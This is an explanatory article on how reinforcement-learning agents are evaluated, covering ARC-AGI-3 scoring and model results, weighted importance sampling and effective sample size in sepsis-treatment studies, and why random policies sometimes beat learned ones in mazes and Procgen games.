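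ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the baseline would be the median player on each level instead, and that the cap would rise to 1.15. When the number of players is even, the baseline is the slower of the middle two. Suppose four people completed a level in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The old baseline would be 30 and the new one 40, so an agent that took 60 actions would earn 44% instead of 25%. The higher cap lets an agent make up for one poor level by doing slightly better than the baseline on others. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

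The new baseline still includes only people who completed the level. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans because at least two people completed each one, usually out of about ten, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. In the game ft09, four of the ten players completed all six levels, and the others completed between none and three. Even if all ten had matched the baseline on every level they finished, their average score would have been 46%.

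The foundation answers that its testers were ordinary members of the public with no special training, so a system with general intelligence should be able to do what they did. This justifies asking whether an AI can complete every game, but it doesn't make 100% the average human score. A model that scores 50% could well be doing better than many of the testers.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best language models scored below 0.4%. The Decoder reported 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for xAI's Grok 4.20. The technical report, from April, gives 0.50% for Opus, 0.40% for Gemini, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok. The new, more lenient baseline may explain some of the increases, but it shouldn't lower any score, so the drop for GPT-5.4 suggests that the runs or the games had also changed. The scores were too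 low for the order of the models to mean much.

Part of the problem was the input and memory available to the models. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in different forms. Given the screen as a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture, it completed the level in 12 to 24 actions. With a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to run code, it needed 6, fewer than the human baseline of about 10. Each form was tried only once, which is little evidence, but the differences are large.

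In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* made a similar point about memory. The settings let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning from one action to the next and condense long histories. No leading model had got past the first level of the game cd82 in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the settings enabled.

ARC Prize now reports results from two set-ups. The standard set-up is the same for every model and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores across six levels of reasoning effort were 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter. The set-up mattered more than how much the model reasoned, since it scored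 at least 96.7% at every level with the adapter but between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard set-up.

Newer models have reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, both from November 2026, but doesn't specify the set-up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a provider adapter to reach 100%, so the fair comparison is with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%.

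In the preview, smart random agents completed the most levels, while the language models that completed few levels used far fewer actions. That contrast has since disappeared. With its adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. An agent that completes nearly every level in fewer actions than a person will score well on both levels completed and RHAE, so the two measures are unlikely to rank it differently.

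ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because a program might solve a game but need far more exploration than a person. It still finds this true of brute-force methods, but leading language models usually need about as many actions as a person, or fewer, once they have worked out how a game functions.

People would still be ahead if the comparison used dollars instead of actions. The maximum-effort run with the adapter cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. RHAE doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only actions in the game.

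Even Tufa Labs, which made StochasticGoose, has moved to language models. In June 2026, it won an interim prize in the new ARC-AGI-3 contest with a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize calls the entry a "spiritual successor" to StochasticGoose. Contest entries must run on a single graphics processor without internet access, and Banwait reports that this one scored only 1.21% on the hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the contest, with a score of 72.56% in the final results in December.

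## Sepsis treatment: a random policy that appears to beat doctors

Researchers can't test an unproven treatment policy on critically ill patients the way ARC Prize tests an agent, by running it through games and counting the levels it completes. Instead, they estimate the policy's reward from records of what doctors did, and these estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2024 study of sepsis treatment, a policy that chose drug doses at random appeared to earn more reward than the doctors, but its score seems to have come largely from one patient's record.

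### Estimating reward from old records

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In intensive care, doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Both treatments carry risks, and the right dose changes with the patient's condition.

An agent would normally learn the right doses by trial and error, but experimenting this way on patients with sepsis would be unethical. Even a trained policy needs some supporting evidence before doctors can try it on patients. Most healthcare agents therefore learn from fixed historical records, as Zhao (2026) explains in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. Researchers usually evaluate them on such records too. Estimating one policy's return from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation.

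A common method is weighted importance sampling (WIS). It gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Let $G_i$ be the return of patient $i$ under the doctors' care. At each step $t$, the patient was in state $s_t$ and received treatment $a_t$. The new policy would have chosen that treatment with probability $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, and the doctors chose it with probability $\pi_D(a_t\mid s_t)$. The patient's weight is the product of the ratios over all $T_i$ steps:

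$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The new policy's estimated return is then the weighted average

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{w_1G_1+w_2G_2+\dots+w_nG_n}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n}.$$

The records show which treatment the doctors chose but not how likely they were to choose it, so researchers have to train a model to estimate $\pi_D$.

The effective sample size (ESS) measures how many patients really contribute to the average:

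$$\text{ESS}=\frac{(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n)^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_n^2}.$$

If 500 patients have equal weights, the ESS is 500. If one of them has nearly all the weight, it is about 1.

### How one patient can fix the score

Sepsis studies usually divide a patient's stay into four-hour steps. They divide each of the two treatments into five dose levels, which gives 25 possible actions at each step. A random policy chooses each action with probability 0.04, including the one recorded in the data.

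Suppose each patient's record has ten steps. If the doctors chose every recorded action with probability 0.5, each ratio is 0.04/0.5, or 0.08, and the patient's weight is $0.08^{10}$, about 0.00000000001. If they chose every recorded action with probability 0.02, each ratio is 2 and the weight is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. One patient with these unusual actions therefore has as much weight as about 95 trillion patients with the ordinary ones.

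In a sample with 999 ordinary patients and one unusual one, the ESS is therefore 1 to many decimal places. The random policy's estimated survival rate is effectively 100% if the unusual patient survived and 0% if that patient died, whatever happened to the other 999.

Such patients aren't very rare. Suppose that at every step the doctors choose a favourite action half the time and split the other half equally among the remaining 24. Then one patient in 1,024 gets a non-favourite action ten times in a row and has a weight of 681. A sample of 500 has a 39% chance of including at least one such patient, who would typically account for about 80% of the total weight.

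With enough records and a correct model of the doctors, WIS would still converge on the right answer. But small errors in the model also compound. If the doctors chose each action with probability 0.04 and the model estimates 0.02, a patient whose weight should be 1 gets a weight of 1,024 after ten actions.

### Ten policies and 17,550 evaluations

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) report the random-policy result in *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate reinforcement learning for treatment decisions. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and followed each patient from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They compared ten policies on nine metrics, three rewards and 13 patient groups, with five random seeds, making 17,550 evaluations.

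Five of the policies were naive baselines, which ignore the patient's condition. Besides the random policy, there were four:

- The no-drug policy almost always gives neither treatment.
- The maximum-dose policy almost always gives the highest dose of both.
- The "alternating" policy doesn't strictly alternate. At each step it is equally likely to give nothing or the maximum of both.
- The frequency policy draws each action as often as it occurs in the training records.

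All but the random and frequency policies also give every other action a tiny probability, which stops weights from being exactly zero.

A sixth policy learned to imitate the doctors. The other four came from reinforcement-learning algorithms: DQN, which was designed for agents that can explore, and CQL, IQL and BCQ, which were designed for fixed records and are less likely to choose actions that doctors rarely took. These four used a single linear layer instead of a deep network, so their results may understate what the algorithms can do.

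The outcome reward is 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. The SOFA reward adds smaller amounts during treatment for changes in organ function and in lactate, a chemical in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen. The NEWS2 reward subtracts a standard score of how ill the patient is, rescaled from 0 to 1, at every step and another 1 if the patient dies, so returns closer to zero are better.

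| Policy | NEWS2 reward | Outcome reward | SOFA reward | Agreement with doctors (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −3.84 | 86.80 | 16.26 | 0.20 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | 84.29 | 13.34 | 0.20 |
| Maximum dose | −4.62 | −89.05 | −12.25 | 0.02 |
| Alternating | −4.58 | 84.29 | 13.34 | 0.20 |
| Frequency | −3.78 | 86.87 | 16.43 | 0.00 |
| Imitation | −4.22 | 86.66 | 15.49 | 0.31 |
| DQN | −3.79 | 87.62 | 12.41 | 0.06 |
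| CQL | −4.10 | 89.37 | 13.84 | 0.33 |
| IQL | −5.83 | 84.29 | 10.24 | 0.34 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | 84.29 | 13.34 | 0.23 |
| Doctors (observed) | −4.39 | 61.54 | 9.47 | – |

The reward columns give WIS estimates for all test patients, except in the last row, which gives the doctors' actual average return. The F1 column gives the patient-wise agreement of the policies trained and tested with the NEWS2 reward.

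With the NEWS2 reward, the random policy beat the doctors and three of the four reinforcement-learning policies. With the SOFA reward, it beat all four reinforcement-learning policies. These policies generally did better with the outcome reward, where DQN and CQL beat every naive baseline, but the random policy still scored 25 points more than the doctors.

The NEWS2 reward has its own fault, which is that ending an episode early can raise the return, as it can for the simulated robots whose penalties outweigh their rewards. Suppose one patient dies after four steps with an illness score of 0.6 at each, while another recovers over 18 steps with an average score of 0.25. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the patient who died has a return of about −3.3 and the one who recovered has about −4.1.

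### Traces of single patients

Four of the ten policies have an outcome score of exactly 84.29, which is suspicious because any survivor with a full 72-hour record would have the same score. Such a record has 18 steps. The survivor's reward of 100 arrives at the last step, and discounting reduces it by 1% for each of the 17 earlier steps, which gives $100\times0.99^{17}$. Three of the four policies (the no-drug policy, the alternating policy and BCQ) also share their scores on the other two rewards, so all nine of their scores may come from one untreated survivor.

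The frequency policy's 86.87 is $100\times0.99^{14}$, the return for a survivor whose record has 15 steps. The random policy's estimates are within 2% of the frequency policy's on all three rewards, which suggests that the same patient largely determined both. This is an inference, because Luo and colleagues don't identify individual patients, but the match is hard to explain otherwise. Taken literally, 84.29 would mean that every patient stayed for the full 72 hours and nobody died.

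The patient groups give more direct evidence. Among patients who were improving moderately, Luo and colleagues separated those with steady illness scores from those whose scores fluctuated. The doctors' average return was almost the same in both groups, 67.49 and 68.67. The random policy's estimated return was −94.09 in the steady group and 88.63 in the fluctuating group. These estimates imply that under the random policy nearly all patients in the steady group would die and nearly all in the fluctuating group would survive, which is implausible.

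Luo and colleagues also tried to stabilize the estimates. One method, bootstrapping, draws 100 new samples of patients from the original set, with repeats allowed, and averages the results. Each patient is missing from about 37% of the samples, which limits that patient's influence. With the NEWS2 reward, bootstrapping lowered the random policy's score from −3.84 to −4.40, about the same as the doctors' −4.39. The random policy still beat IQL, which scored −5.31.

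Another method caps every weight at 1. This wouldn't help in the ten-step example, where a weight of 1 would still be far larger than all the others. In the study, the random policy still came out ahead of the doctors under this cap, at −3.97.

The result also depended on the model of the doctors' decisions. Luo and colleagues recalibrated it, which is meant to bring its probabilities closer to the true frequencies. The random policy's plain estimate then fell to −4.47, just below the doctors' value, and its capped estimate fell from −3.97 to −5.82. The policy, the patients and their outcomes had not changed, so the whole difference came from the estimated probabilities. The model was least accurate where it predicted small probabilities, which produce the largest weights.

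A different type of estimator didn't solve the problem. A doubly robust estimate combines importance weights with a model that predicts returns, and in theory it remains valid if either part is right. With the NEWS2 reward, it scored every policy far above the doctors, and the maximum-dose policy came second of the ten. With the outcome reward, it scored every policy between about −1 and 0, far below the doctors' 61.54. Luo and colleagues suggest that both parts were wrong.

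### Agreement with doctors

Ranking the policies by agreement with doctors gives a very different order. IQL has the highest F1 score, 0.34, although its NEWS2 estimate is by far the lowest. The random policy's 0.20 is probably too high, because random guessing among 25 actions would match the doctors only about 4% of the time. The no-drug policy has the same score, so the calculation may have used the random policy's most likely action and broken the 25-way tie by taking the first action on the list, which is no treatment.

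The frequency policy has a different problem. The study's appendix lists doctors as giving no treatment in only 0.14% of steps, but if that were right, the no-drug policy could hardly have an F1 score of 0.20. The frequencies may be in the wrong order, in which case the policy with the best NEWS2 estimate wasn't the one the researchers intended to test.

A policy can agree closely with doctors and still choose the wrong treatment, because a perfect imitator would repeat their mistakes. A policy that improved on their care would have to disagree with them somewhere. Several treatments might also be equally good for the same patient, and the F1 score penalizes a slightly different dose as much as an extreme one. But when agreement is low, the records contain little direct evidence about the policy. DQN had the best NEWS2 estimate of the learned policies and agreed with the doctors least, with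 an F1 score of 0.06, so there is little reason to trust its estimate.

### The patients who still count

These problems were known well before 2024. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a sepsis policy on MIMIC-III and tested it on 3,855 patients. The policy always chose a single action, so any patient whose doctors had departed from it even once received a weight of zero. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action kept only 167. (Gottesman and colleagues call these counts the effective sample size, but the formula above would give smaller numbers unless all the remaining weights were equal.)

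The 25 patients also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. This is because a shorter record has fewer chances to differ from the policy.

With one version of WIS, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. The estimate counted only patients whose doctors had given them neither fluids nor vasopressors, and doctors mostly leave patients untreated when they are less ill. The untreated patients' good outcomes made the no-treatment policy look good for everyone.

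Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem in a simpler method that doesn't use weights. Researchers plotted the death rate against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended, and took it as evidence for the policy if deaths were lowest where the difference was zero. But a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment produced similar curves. Sicker patients receive much larger doses, and most of the recommended doses were tiny by comparison, so the chart mainly showed that patients on large doses die more often.

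### Confounding

Confounding occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome, which makes it hard to tell what the treatment did. Here, severe illness leads doctors to treat more aggressively and also makes death more likely.

Suppose a hospital has 100 severe patients, of whom 40% die, and 100 mild ones, of whom 5% die. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones, and the drug has no effect. The treated group will have 33 deaths and the untreated group 12. If the records leave out severity, WIS will estimate that never giving the drug would cut the death rate from 22.5% to 12%.

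If the records include severity, the weights can correct this. A severe patient had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each untreated severe patient gets a weight of 5, while each untreated mild patient gets 1.25. The estimated death rate is then 22.5%, which is correct for a drug that has no effect.

Real records never include everything a doctor notices, and no statistical test can confirm that they include enough. This affected the policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients in the records aggressively, and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an option doctors had almost never tried.

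Confounding can also mislead an estimator that uses no importance weights. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026), who works for a medical AI company, studied 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea and trained a policy to choose among six drug combinations, mostly for preventing blood clots. The reward depended mainly on how disabled the patient was three months later. Rhee evaluated the policy with fitted Q evaluation, which trains a model to predict the return under the new policy.

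The policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069, with a p-value of 0.048. When the reward also included a penalty when patients got worse within the first three days, the advantage rose to 0.0101 and the p-value fell to 0.0002. The effect is only about 6% of the smallest change in disability that doctors consider important, even though the statistical evidence looks strong.

Much of the reward, however, reflected how ill the patients were at the start. A model that used their condition and history, but not their treatment, explained 70% of the variation in later disability. Rhee subtracted the model's predictions from the reward, did the same for early deterioration, and repeated the evaluation. The policy's advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). When disability was measured after one year, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to slightly below zero.

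The correction may also have removed some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it removed at most 27%, which would still leave a very small effect. The study shows that a p-value of 0.0002 can depend on how the reward handles the severity of the original illness, but it doesn't prove that the policy was no better than the doctors.

### What a minimum effective sample size can fix

A common rule of thumb calls for an effective sample size (ESS) of at least 10% of the number of patients. Rhee's importance weights had an ESS of 93.6, or 0.21% of the number of patients, so the study relied on fitted Q evaluation instead.

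Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report a more extreme case. They tested several policies on 500 patients from MIMIC-III. The random policy's ESS was 1.0, with a single patient holding about 99% of the weight. Its doubly robust estimate was −1.50, below the lowest possible return of −1, while the doctors' estimate was 0.67. This random policy therefore looked much worse than the doctors, whereas Luo and colleagues' had looked better. When one patient has nearly all the weight, the estimate can make a random policy look either better or worse than the doctors.

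Requiring a minimum ESS would have ruled out this estimate, but it would also have ruled out the study's main result. In the new system, a language model proposes treatments and a second model picks one. The system's estimated value was 0.88, significantly above the doctors', but its ESS was only 1.9. Even a policy trained purely to imitate the doctors had an ESS of 2.5, because small differences at each step multiply over a long stay. The doubly robust estimates also use a model of returns, so they don't depend entirely on two or three patients. Fitted Q evaluation favoured the new system too. Pei and colleagues accept that the low ESS limits what the results can show.

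A minimum ESS also guards against choosing a policy because a few patients happened to survive. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, scored survival as 100 and death as 0, and the doctors' average was 94.09. Among their candidate policies, estimates were close to 100 when the ESS was small and fell as it grew. Luck would produce this pattern, since all the patients in a random group of five would survive about three times in four.

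They therefore chose the highest-scoring policy above a minimum ESS. They had no standard criterion for this minimum, so they set it by hand, at 40 to 300 depending on the set-up. On new test patients, 11 of the 32 chosen policies fell below their minimum. One of these had an ESS of just 2.19 but the highest WIS estimate, 96.88, of the eight policies tested on data in two-hour steps. With the usual four-hour steps, none of the eight policies had an ESS as high as 10% of the number of test patients, which was roughly 2,760.

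An estimate can meet the 10% rule and still be imprecise. For 500 patients, the rule requires an ESS of only 50. If about 15% of patients die, as in Pei and colleagues' test set, the margin of error on a survival rate from 50 patients is about 10 percentage points either way, and few changes in treatment would have an effect that large.

The ESS also doesn't measure confounding. In the invented hospital, leaving severity out of the records gives the no-drug policy an ESS of 100 out of 200 and a wrong estimate. Including severity corrects the estimate but lowers the ESS to 64, so anyone who preferred the analysis with the higher ESS would choose the wrong one.

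A poor model of the doctors can produce a perfect ESS. If the model gave each of the 25 actions the same probability, every ratio for the random policy would be 0.04/0.04, or 1. All patients would then have equal weight, the ESS would be 100%, and the random policy's estimated return would equal the doctors'.

The easiest way to raise the ESS is to make the policy more like the doctors. Gottesman and colleagues recommend staying close to current practice for this reason, which is probably sensible for a first trial, but it changes which policy the researchers are testing. At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues mixed the policies with the doctors' own choices, using a mixture that gave their main candidates an ESS of at least 10% on validation patients. The mixed random policy scored 0.330, the same as the doctors. That score is for doctors' choices with some randomness added, so it doesn't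 show that random treatment is as good as medical care. The new system's advantage shrank from 0.21 to 0.06, and the 95% interval included zero.

Zhao recommends reporting the ESS along with several estimators, uncertainty intervals and simple baselines, but treats all of this as early evidence. Estimators that agree may still share the same mistaken assumptions. The next steps are to run the policy alongside the doctors without affecting care, and then to test it in a controlled trial, where researchers can measure the outcomes of patients treated under it.

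## Unseen mazes: when acting at random really is better

The random sepsis policy scored high because of a poor estimate, but a random policy can also score higher because it does the task better. This can happen when an agent can't tell apart two situations that need different actions, so it keeps making the same mistake.

### A corridor with reversed controls

A standard textbook example is a corridor with three positions and a goal just past the third. The agent starts at the first position and can choose left or right. Choosing left at the first position has no effect. The second position reverses the controls, so choosing right there moves the agent left. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, and it cannot tell the three positions apart.

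This is partial observability, where the observation leaves out something the agent needs to choose well. Without memory, the agent must choose right with the same probability $p$ everywhere. If it always chooses right, it moves back and forth between the first two positions forever, and if it always chooses left, it never leaves the first.

Let $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ be the expected number of steps to the goal from each position. Each step takes the agent to a neighbouring position or leaves it in place, so

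$$\begin{aligned}N_1&=1+pN_2+(1-p)N_1,\\ N_2&=1+pN_1+(1-p)N_3,\\ N_3&=1+(1-p)N_2.\end{aligned}$$

The first equation simplifies to $N_1=N_2+1/p$. Substituting this and the third equation into the second gives $p(1-p)N_2=3-p$. The expected return from the start is therefore

$$-N_1=-\left(\frac{3-p}{p(1-p)}+\frac1p\right)=\frac{2p-4}{p(1-p)}.$$

An agent that chooses left or right by flipping a fair coin has an expected return of −12. The best probability of choosing right is $p = 2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59, which only improves the return to −11.7. So the fair coin is almost as good as any policy without memory can be. An agent that chooses right 95% of the time averages −44, and one that chooses left 95% of the time averages −82.

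The coin policy really does perform better here. With a limit of 50 steps, it reaches the goal in 99.3% of episodes and the two deterministic policies never do, so it has a higher success rate and a higher return. Reward per step is −1 for all three policies, so it can't distinguish them.

### How a visible maze can hide information

A maze can pose the same problem even if the whole layout is on the screen. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains that the agent's own knowledge can be incomplete. An agent trained on only a few mazes may have several ways of reading the picture that all worked in training but disagree about a new maze. It doesn't know which one is right, and the answer stays the same throughout the episode, like the position of the reversed controls.

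Training gives the agent no reason to allow for this. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can either look through every window, which finds them 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map. It can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so it learns to rely on maps. If it then misreads more than 5% of maps in new zoos, it would have done better by looking through the windows.

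One test of this idea was a guessing game in which the agent has to name the piece of clothing in a picture, choosing from ten labels. The agent loses 1 point for each wrong guess and tries again with the same picture, for up to 20 guesses. An agent trained with DQN on 10,000 pictures always gave the same answer to the same picture, so if its first guess was wrong, the next 19 were too. On new pictures, it did worse than both a version that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training.

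Suppose the agent assigns a new picture an 80% chance of being a shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat, and these probabilities are accurate.

| Policy | First guess right | Right within 20 guesses | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 80% | 80% | 4.0 |
| Random among all ten labels | 10% | 88% | 7.9 |
| "Shirt" 80% of the time, "coat" 20% | 68% | 99.8% | 1.0 |
| "Shirt" two-thirds of the time, "coat" one-third | 60% | nearly 100% | 0.8 |
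| "Shirt" first, then "coat" | 80% | 100% | 0.2 |

The random policy has a higher success rate than the policy that always answers "shirt", but a lower return, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. The two policies that choose randomly between the plausible labels do better on both measures. The two-thirds policy follows a rule that Ghosh and colleagues derive for agents without memory, which is to guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here the square roots are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the policy guesses "shirt" two-thirds of the time. Compared with guessing "shirt" 80% of the time, this is less accurate on the first guess but makes long runs of mistakes less likely when the picture is a coat.

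### Learning to explore new mazes

Researchers often study this problem with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates the levels, so agents can train on some and be tested on new ones. In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. In Heist, a thief has to collect keys and open coloured locks to reach a gem. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 200 levels for the easy versions.

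Solving a level in Maze or Heist earns 10 points and nothing else earns any, so the average return is ten times the success rate. As a baseline, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies that couldn't see the screen. These scored 5 in Maze and 3.5 in Heist, so they solved about 50% and 35% of the levels.

When Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on only 50 mazes, its score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. Their method, LEEP, avoided this decline. It trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels and combines them so that the result keeps any action at least one of them favours. The combined policy is therefore more random where the four disagree.

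In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) replaced random actions with learned exploration. They trained an agent that earned more reward the more its current screen differed from earlier screens in the same episode. In Maze, this exploration reward was only 1.7% lower on new levels than on the 200 training levels, while the task reward for agents trained to find the cheese was 38.8% lower. (An appendix gives the exploration gap as 7.7% for the setting the researchers chose, still much smaller than the task gap.) They suggest that an agent can memorise the route to the cheese in each training maze, while exploration is more varied and so harder to memorise.

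A gap of 1.7% means that the agent explores new mazes almost as well as familiar ones, but the gap doesn't measure whether the agent finds the cheese. The exploring agent learned to avoid the cheese because reaching it ends the episode and stops the exploration reward, so a perfect explorer of this kind could have a gap of 0% and a success rate of 0%.

Zisselman and colleagues therefore combined the explorer with ten networks trained on the task reward. At each step, each network proposes an action. In Maze, if at least six agree, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the explorer takes over for a short, random number of steps. The number is random because the agent could otherwise loop forever, with the explorer leaving a corridor and the networks going back in.

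| Agent | Success in training mazes | Success in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91% | 56% |
| PPO with memory | 95% | 54% |
| Ten networks, random action when they disagree | 93% | 62% |
| LEEP | 94% | 66% |
| Ten networks, explorer when they disagree | 96% | 83% |

All five agents do well in the training mazes, but in new ones PPO does only slightly better than the policy that gets no screen input. Adding random actions to the ten networks helps a little, and using the explorer's actions instead helps much more. In Heist, PPO solved 24% of new levels, fewer than the policy without screen input, while the combined agent solved 74%. Longer training doesn't seem to close the gap, since PPO still solved only 58% of new mazes after twice as many steps.

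The method helps less in games where getting lost isn't the main problem. In FruitBot, where a robot steers through gaps in walls and collects fruit, the combined agent and PPO both scored 26.2. The researchers chose the required number of votes separately for each game, which may have helped the combined agent somewhat.

### Sampled and greedy scores for the same agent

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested the same PPO agents with both sampled and greedy actions, and ran a random policy on the same new levels. The agents had trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number. The scores are averages over six training runs per game.

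| Game | Random policy | Learned policy, sampled | Learned policy, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, where a robot digs through dirt to collect diamonds, the sampled policy scored five times as much as the random policy. The greedy version scored about half as much as the random policy and was below it in all six runs. Anyone who saw only the greedy score would conclude that training had made the agent worse than chance, although it had learned something useful.

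In Heist, by contrast, the random policy solved about 32% of new levels, the sampled policy 29% and the greedy policy 5%. Sampling avoids the further drop caused by greedy evaluation, but there is no evidence that the learned policy does better than chance even when sampled, because the difference between 32% and 29% is well within the margin of error.

Keshari suggests that the greedy policies may repeat a failing route that a random policy would eventually leave, as in the corridor. Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, for example, three of them move the robot left. If each has a probability of 15% and moving up has 25%, greedy evaluation chooses up, even though the total probability of moving left is 45%. Keshari added together the probabilities of equivalent actions and retested the greedy policies. They still scored below the random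 policy in Miner and Heist, so duplicate actions are probably not the main cause. The test was only approximate, though, and didn't show directly that the agents were stuck in loops.

Greedy evaluation scored higher than sampling in all six FruitBot runs and five of the six BossFight runs. FruitBot keeps scrolling whatever the agent does, so the agent is less likely to get stuck, and an occasional unlikely action may be a mistake.

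Sampling and greedy selection also give similar results when a policy strongly prefers one action. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) trained an agent to choose rules for assigning jobs to machines, and the two methods led to similar completion times. The policy usually gave one rule nearly all the probability, and different rules often picked the same job anyway.

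Greedy evaluation can also make an agent seem to generalise better. In Heist, the agent's score fell by 0.71 points between training levels and new ones under greedy evaluation, compared with 1.54 when its actions were sampled. But the greedy policy scored below the random policy on both sets of levels, so its gap was smaller mostly because its training score was already low.

### Where random actions do harm

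A random policy can beat a learned one without being any good. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions, "stay" and "switch". In one version with numbers filled in, switching earns 1 point per step in 99% of possible worlds and costs 199 points per step in the other 1%. Always switching is the best policy in 99 worlds out of 100, but its average is

$$0.99\times1-0.01\times199=-1.$$

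A random policy switches half the time and averages −0.5, so its higher rank is correct. A policy that always stays scores 0, which is better than both. Including this do-nothing policy as a baseline would show that the random policy did better only because it switched, and so lost reward, less often.

Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can also fail, because the agent needs to act randomly only where it is uncertain. Another of their examples is a branching path where the goal is at either the far left or the far right, and the agent doesn't know which. A wrong ending sends it back to the start. With ten turns, the best policy without memory picks a direction at random at the first turn and then keeps going the same way, so it needs 2 attempts on average. A policy that always goes left solves half the episodes on the first attempt and never solves the rest. A policy that chooses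 randomly at every turn needs 1,024 attempts on average. Even adding a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each of the last nine turns raises the best policy's average from 2 attempts to about 5.

Random movement also becomes much slower as distances grow. Walking straight down a 20-step corridor takes 20 steps, while an agent that picks at random between the open directions at each step takes 400 on average. In some tasks a single wrong move is dangerous, and Zisselman and colleagues warn that an agent should limit its exploration there.

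### Using memory to rule out failed routes

An agent with memory can escape these loops without acting at random. In the three-position corridor, it only has to remember its last action. This lets it tell the three positions apart, so a deterministic policy works. The agent goes right, left, then right, and reaches the goal in 3 steps instead of nearly 12. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) uses the general version of this method, which treats a short memory as part of the observation.

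In the guessing game, memory lets the agent cross off wrong labels, which reduces the average number of wrong guesses from 0.8 to 0.2. In a maze without loops, an agent that keeps its right hand on the wall will eventually visit every corridor, and it has to remember only which way it is facing. Zisselman and colleagues used this rule as the standard for good exploration in Maze. Some of the exploratory agents in the ARC-AGI-3 preview also kept a record of what they had tried.

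An agent with memory won't necessarily use it this way. In the table of maze results, PPO did slightly better with memory in the training mazes and slightly worse in new ones. Zisselman and colleagues showed the problem more clearly by hiding the walls and the cheese, so the agent could see only its own position. After training on 128 of these mazes, an agent with memory solved 85% of them, but in new mazes it did no better than a random policy. It had learned to work out which training maze it was in and follow the route it remembered. Memory did help the explorer in Maze, because the explorer's reward depended on not going back to places it had already been.

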